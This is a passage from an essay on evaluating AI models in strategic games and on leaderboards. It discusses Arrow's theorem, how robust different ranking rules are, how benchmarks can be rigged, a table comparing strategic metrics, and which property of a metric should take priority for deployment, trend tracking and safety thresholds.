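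The cardinal result follows partly from the method. Randomising 90% of a task's answers shrinks the expected gaps between models on that task to a tenth, which is equivalent to cutting its weight by the same factor. No choice of weights can change the ranking if all tasks agree, but some choice probably can if they disagree. Critics could also object that a task's weight is not an irrelevant detail. But the experiment shows how much existing rankings depend on a choice that most readers never see. Even when at least half of every task's answers stayed intact, 13% of OpenLLM's pairs could swap order.

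### Does the result reach strategic evaluation?

Arrow's theorem applies to a leaderboard that ranks models separately on several strategic games and then combines the rankings, but not to *GENSTRAT*'s ratings, which use the size of each win.

Strategic evaluation also has a source of instability that Zhang and Hardt's set-up leaves out. In their analogy, adding a new model doesn't change how a task ranks the existing ones. In a tournament, the new model is also an opponent, so it can change the ranking within a single game. Leaning leads Steady in a pool of 80% players, but falls behind when enough best-replying opponents join. This reversal happens within one game, even though a one-task benchmark has no diversity and should be perfectly stable by Zhang and Hardt's account. Their result is therefore relevant to strategic leaderboards but understates how unstable they can be.

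One way around Arrow's theorem is to assign probabilities to the models instead of ranking them. The voting rule that Lanctot and colleagues recommend, maximal lotteries, does this and meets a version of the independence condition. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) translates such properties into practical guarantees. For example, an agent that beats every rival gets a probability of one. According to the paper, the guarantees can fail when researchers add a smoothing term to the calculation. When three models form an evenly balanced cycle, each gets a probability of one third, which is fair but doesn't help a buyer choose.

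### Later replies

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) challenge the universality condition. Real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, and some patterns allow majority voting to meet all the other conditions. One such pattern occurs when the models can be lined up so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it.

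They tested this on HELM's results for MMLU, a benchmark of 57 school and professional subjects, with metrics as the voters. Majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of nearly 200,000 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% for sets of three accuracy metrics but 81% for one accuracy metric combined with speed and answer length. Stable rankings were easiest to achieve when the metrics measured nearly the same thing, which fits Zhang and Hardt's trade-off. Most of the comparisons involved only a few models, and the patterns became rarer as more models were added.

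If no consistent ranking exists, they advise evaluators to check whether one model beats all the others. If none does, evaluators should report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 gave only a clear winner, and 18 of the other 19 gave a shortlist.

A metric can be robust in one way and fragile in another. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under average win rate, 13 under a plain average of scores, and 12 under majority voting. Average win rate is the hardest of these rules to rig this way, but it is also the rule whose ranking can change when another model is added.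 An evaluator choosing a rule has to decide which threat is more likely.

### The strategic metrics compared

| Metric | Robustness | Interpretability | Operational meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from equilibrium | Weak, because it depends on which equilibrium the solver returns | Good, as a share of probability that would have to move | Weak, because equal distances can have different costs |
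| Exploitability | Good in solved games, because it doesn't depend on a pool of opponents | Good, as a loss per round | Mixed, because it limits losses but may not match ordinary results |
| Regret | Mixed, because it depends on the opponents met | Good, as payoff given up | Mixed, because two players with no regret can still reach a poor joint outcome |
| Average winnings | Mixed, because a new pool can reverse the order | Good, in chips or dollars | Strong if users will meet similar opponents |
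| Win rate | Mixed, for the same reason | Good, as a share of games won | Strong only if every win is worth the same |
| Elo rating | Mixed, because copies distort it when results form cycles | Good, because a gap gives a chance of winning | Good within a similar pool, but poor for unusual pairings |
| Clone-invariant rating | Strong against exact copies, but removing a key rival can change it | Weak, because it is an average against an equilibrium mix | Weak, because few users will meet that mix |
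| Fitted λ | Weak, because it changes with the payoffs and the game | Weak, because zero can mean random play or steady cooperation | Weak, because it barely beat a coin flip in the audited game |
| Reasoning depth | Weak, because it varies widely between games | Good only in games where each level makes a different move | Weak, because success in one game poorly predicts success in another |
| Cooperation rate | Weak, because new labels can change it | Good, as a share of moves | Weak, because it hides when a player defects and at what cost |

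No metric is strong on all three properties. Average winnings come closest when the user knows the likely opponents, and exploitability comes closest when the user doesn't.

### Which property should lead?

**Choosing a model to deploy.** Operational meaning should take priority here, because the company has one setting in mind and can test for it. It should estimate who its agent will meet, run the candidates against similar opponents, compare average winnings, and then check how large s would have to be to reverse the choice. If the company thinks s is about 0.1 and the choice reverses at 0.5, it can choose Leaning with some confidence. If its estimate of s runs from 0.3 to 0.7, the test is inconclusive, and learning more about the opponents would help more than playing more rounds.

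When evaluators track progress over years, they should give priority to interpretability, especially the meaning of differences, because a trend is a series of differences. Win rate against other current models is a poor choice because an average model always wins about half its games, even if every model improves. Average winnings against a fixed set of programs keep the same unit from year to year, but they lose some operational meaning because few users will ever encounter those programs. The programs will also become too easy, and evaluators should then add harder ones while some models still play both sets, to link the scores much as the Epoch index links old and new benchmarks.

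Robustness should take priority when a metric is used to set a safety threshold, because developers have a reason to get a passing score and attackers will look for the weakest point. A worst-case measure suits this better than an average, since a determined attacker makes s equal to 1. In large games, where testing an agent against a trained attacker can't prove that it is safe, a workable rule would specify the attacker's budget as well as the permitted loss. The threshold's value also needs a justification, such as the largest loss a bank could absorb.

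If judges score the test, they need to agree closely enough to support the decision. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes minimum agreement levels of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system can be deployed, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee a valid test. Caban cites a benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks, a flaw that perfect agreement between judges would not reveal.

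### One score or several?

A single score is easy to remember and hard to quote selectively. Chromium's guide to measuring web browsers recommends one main metric for each aspect of the user's experience, because several can confuse readers and give that aspect too much weight. But a single score also gives developers one target. The guide describes sites that postponed work until after the event that counted as "loaded", which improved their measured loading time but didn't necessarily make the page ready sooner.

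A small set of scores makes conflicts visible, but it also lets readers and developers pick the score they like. If you compare two equally good models on three independent scores, each has an 88% chance of leading on at least one. With five scores, the chance is 97%. Real scores are usually correlated, which lowers these figures, but two developers can still both truthfully claim to lead, as happens with Steady and Leaning on only two scores.

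Two or three scores are worth that drawback if evaluators choose them before seeing the results, name the use each one serves, and always publish them together. Evaluators should also state where the ranking changes. For the small game, a useful report would be, "Leaning averages 0.60 a round against ordinary opponents and −0.20 against a best reply, while Steady averages 0.20 against both. Leaning is the better choice if fewer than half of opponents play the best reply and the rest choose A 80% of the time."
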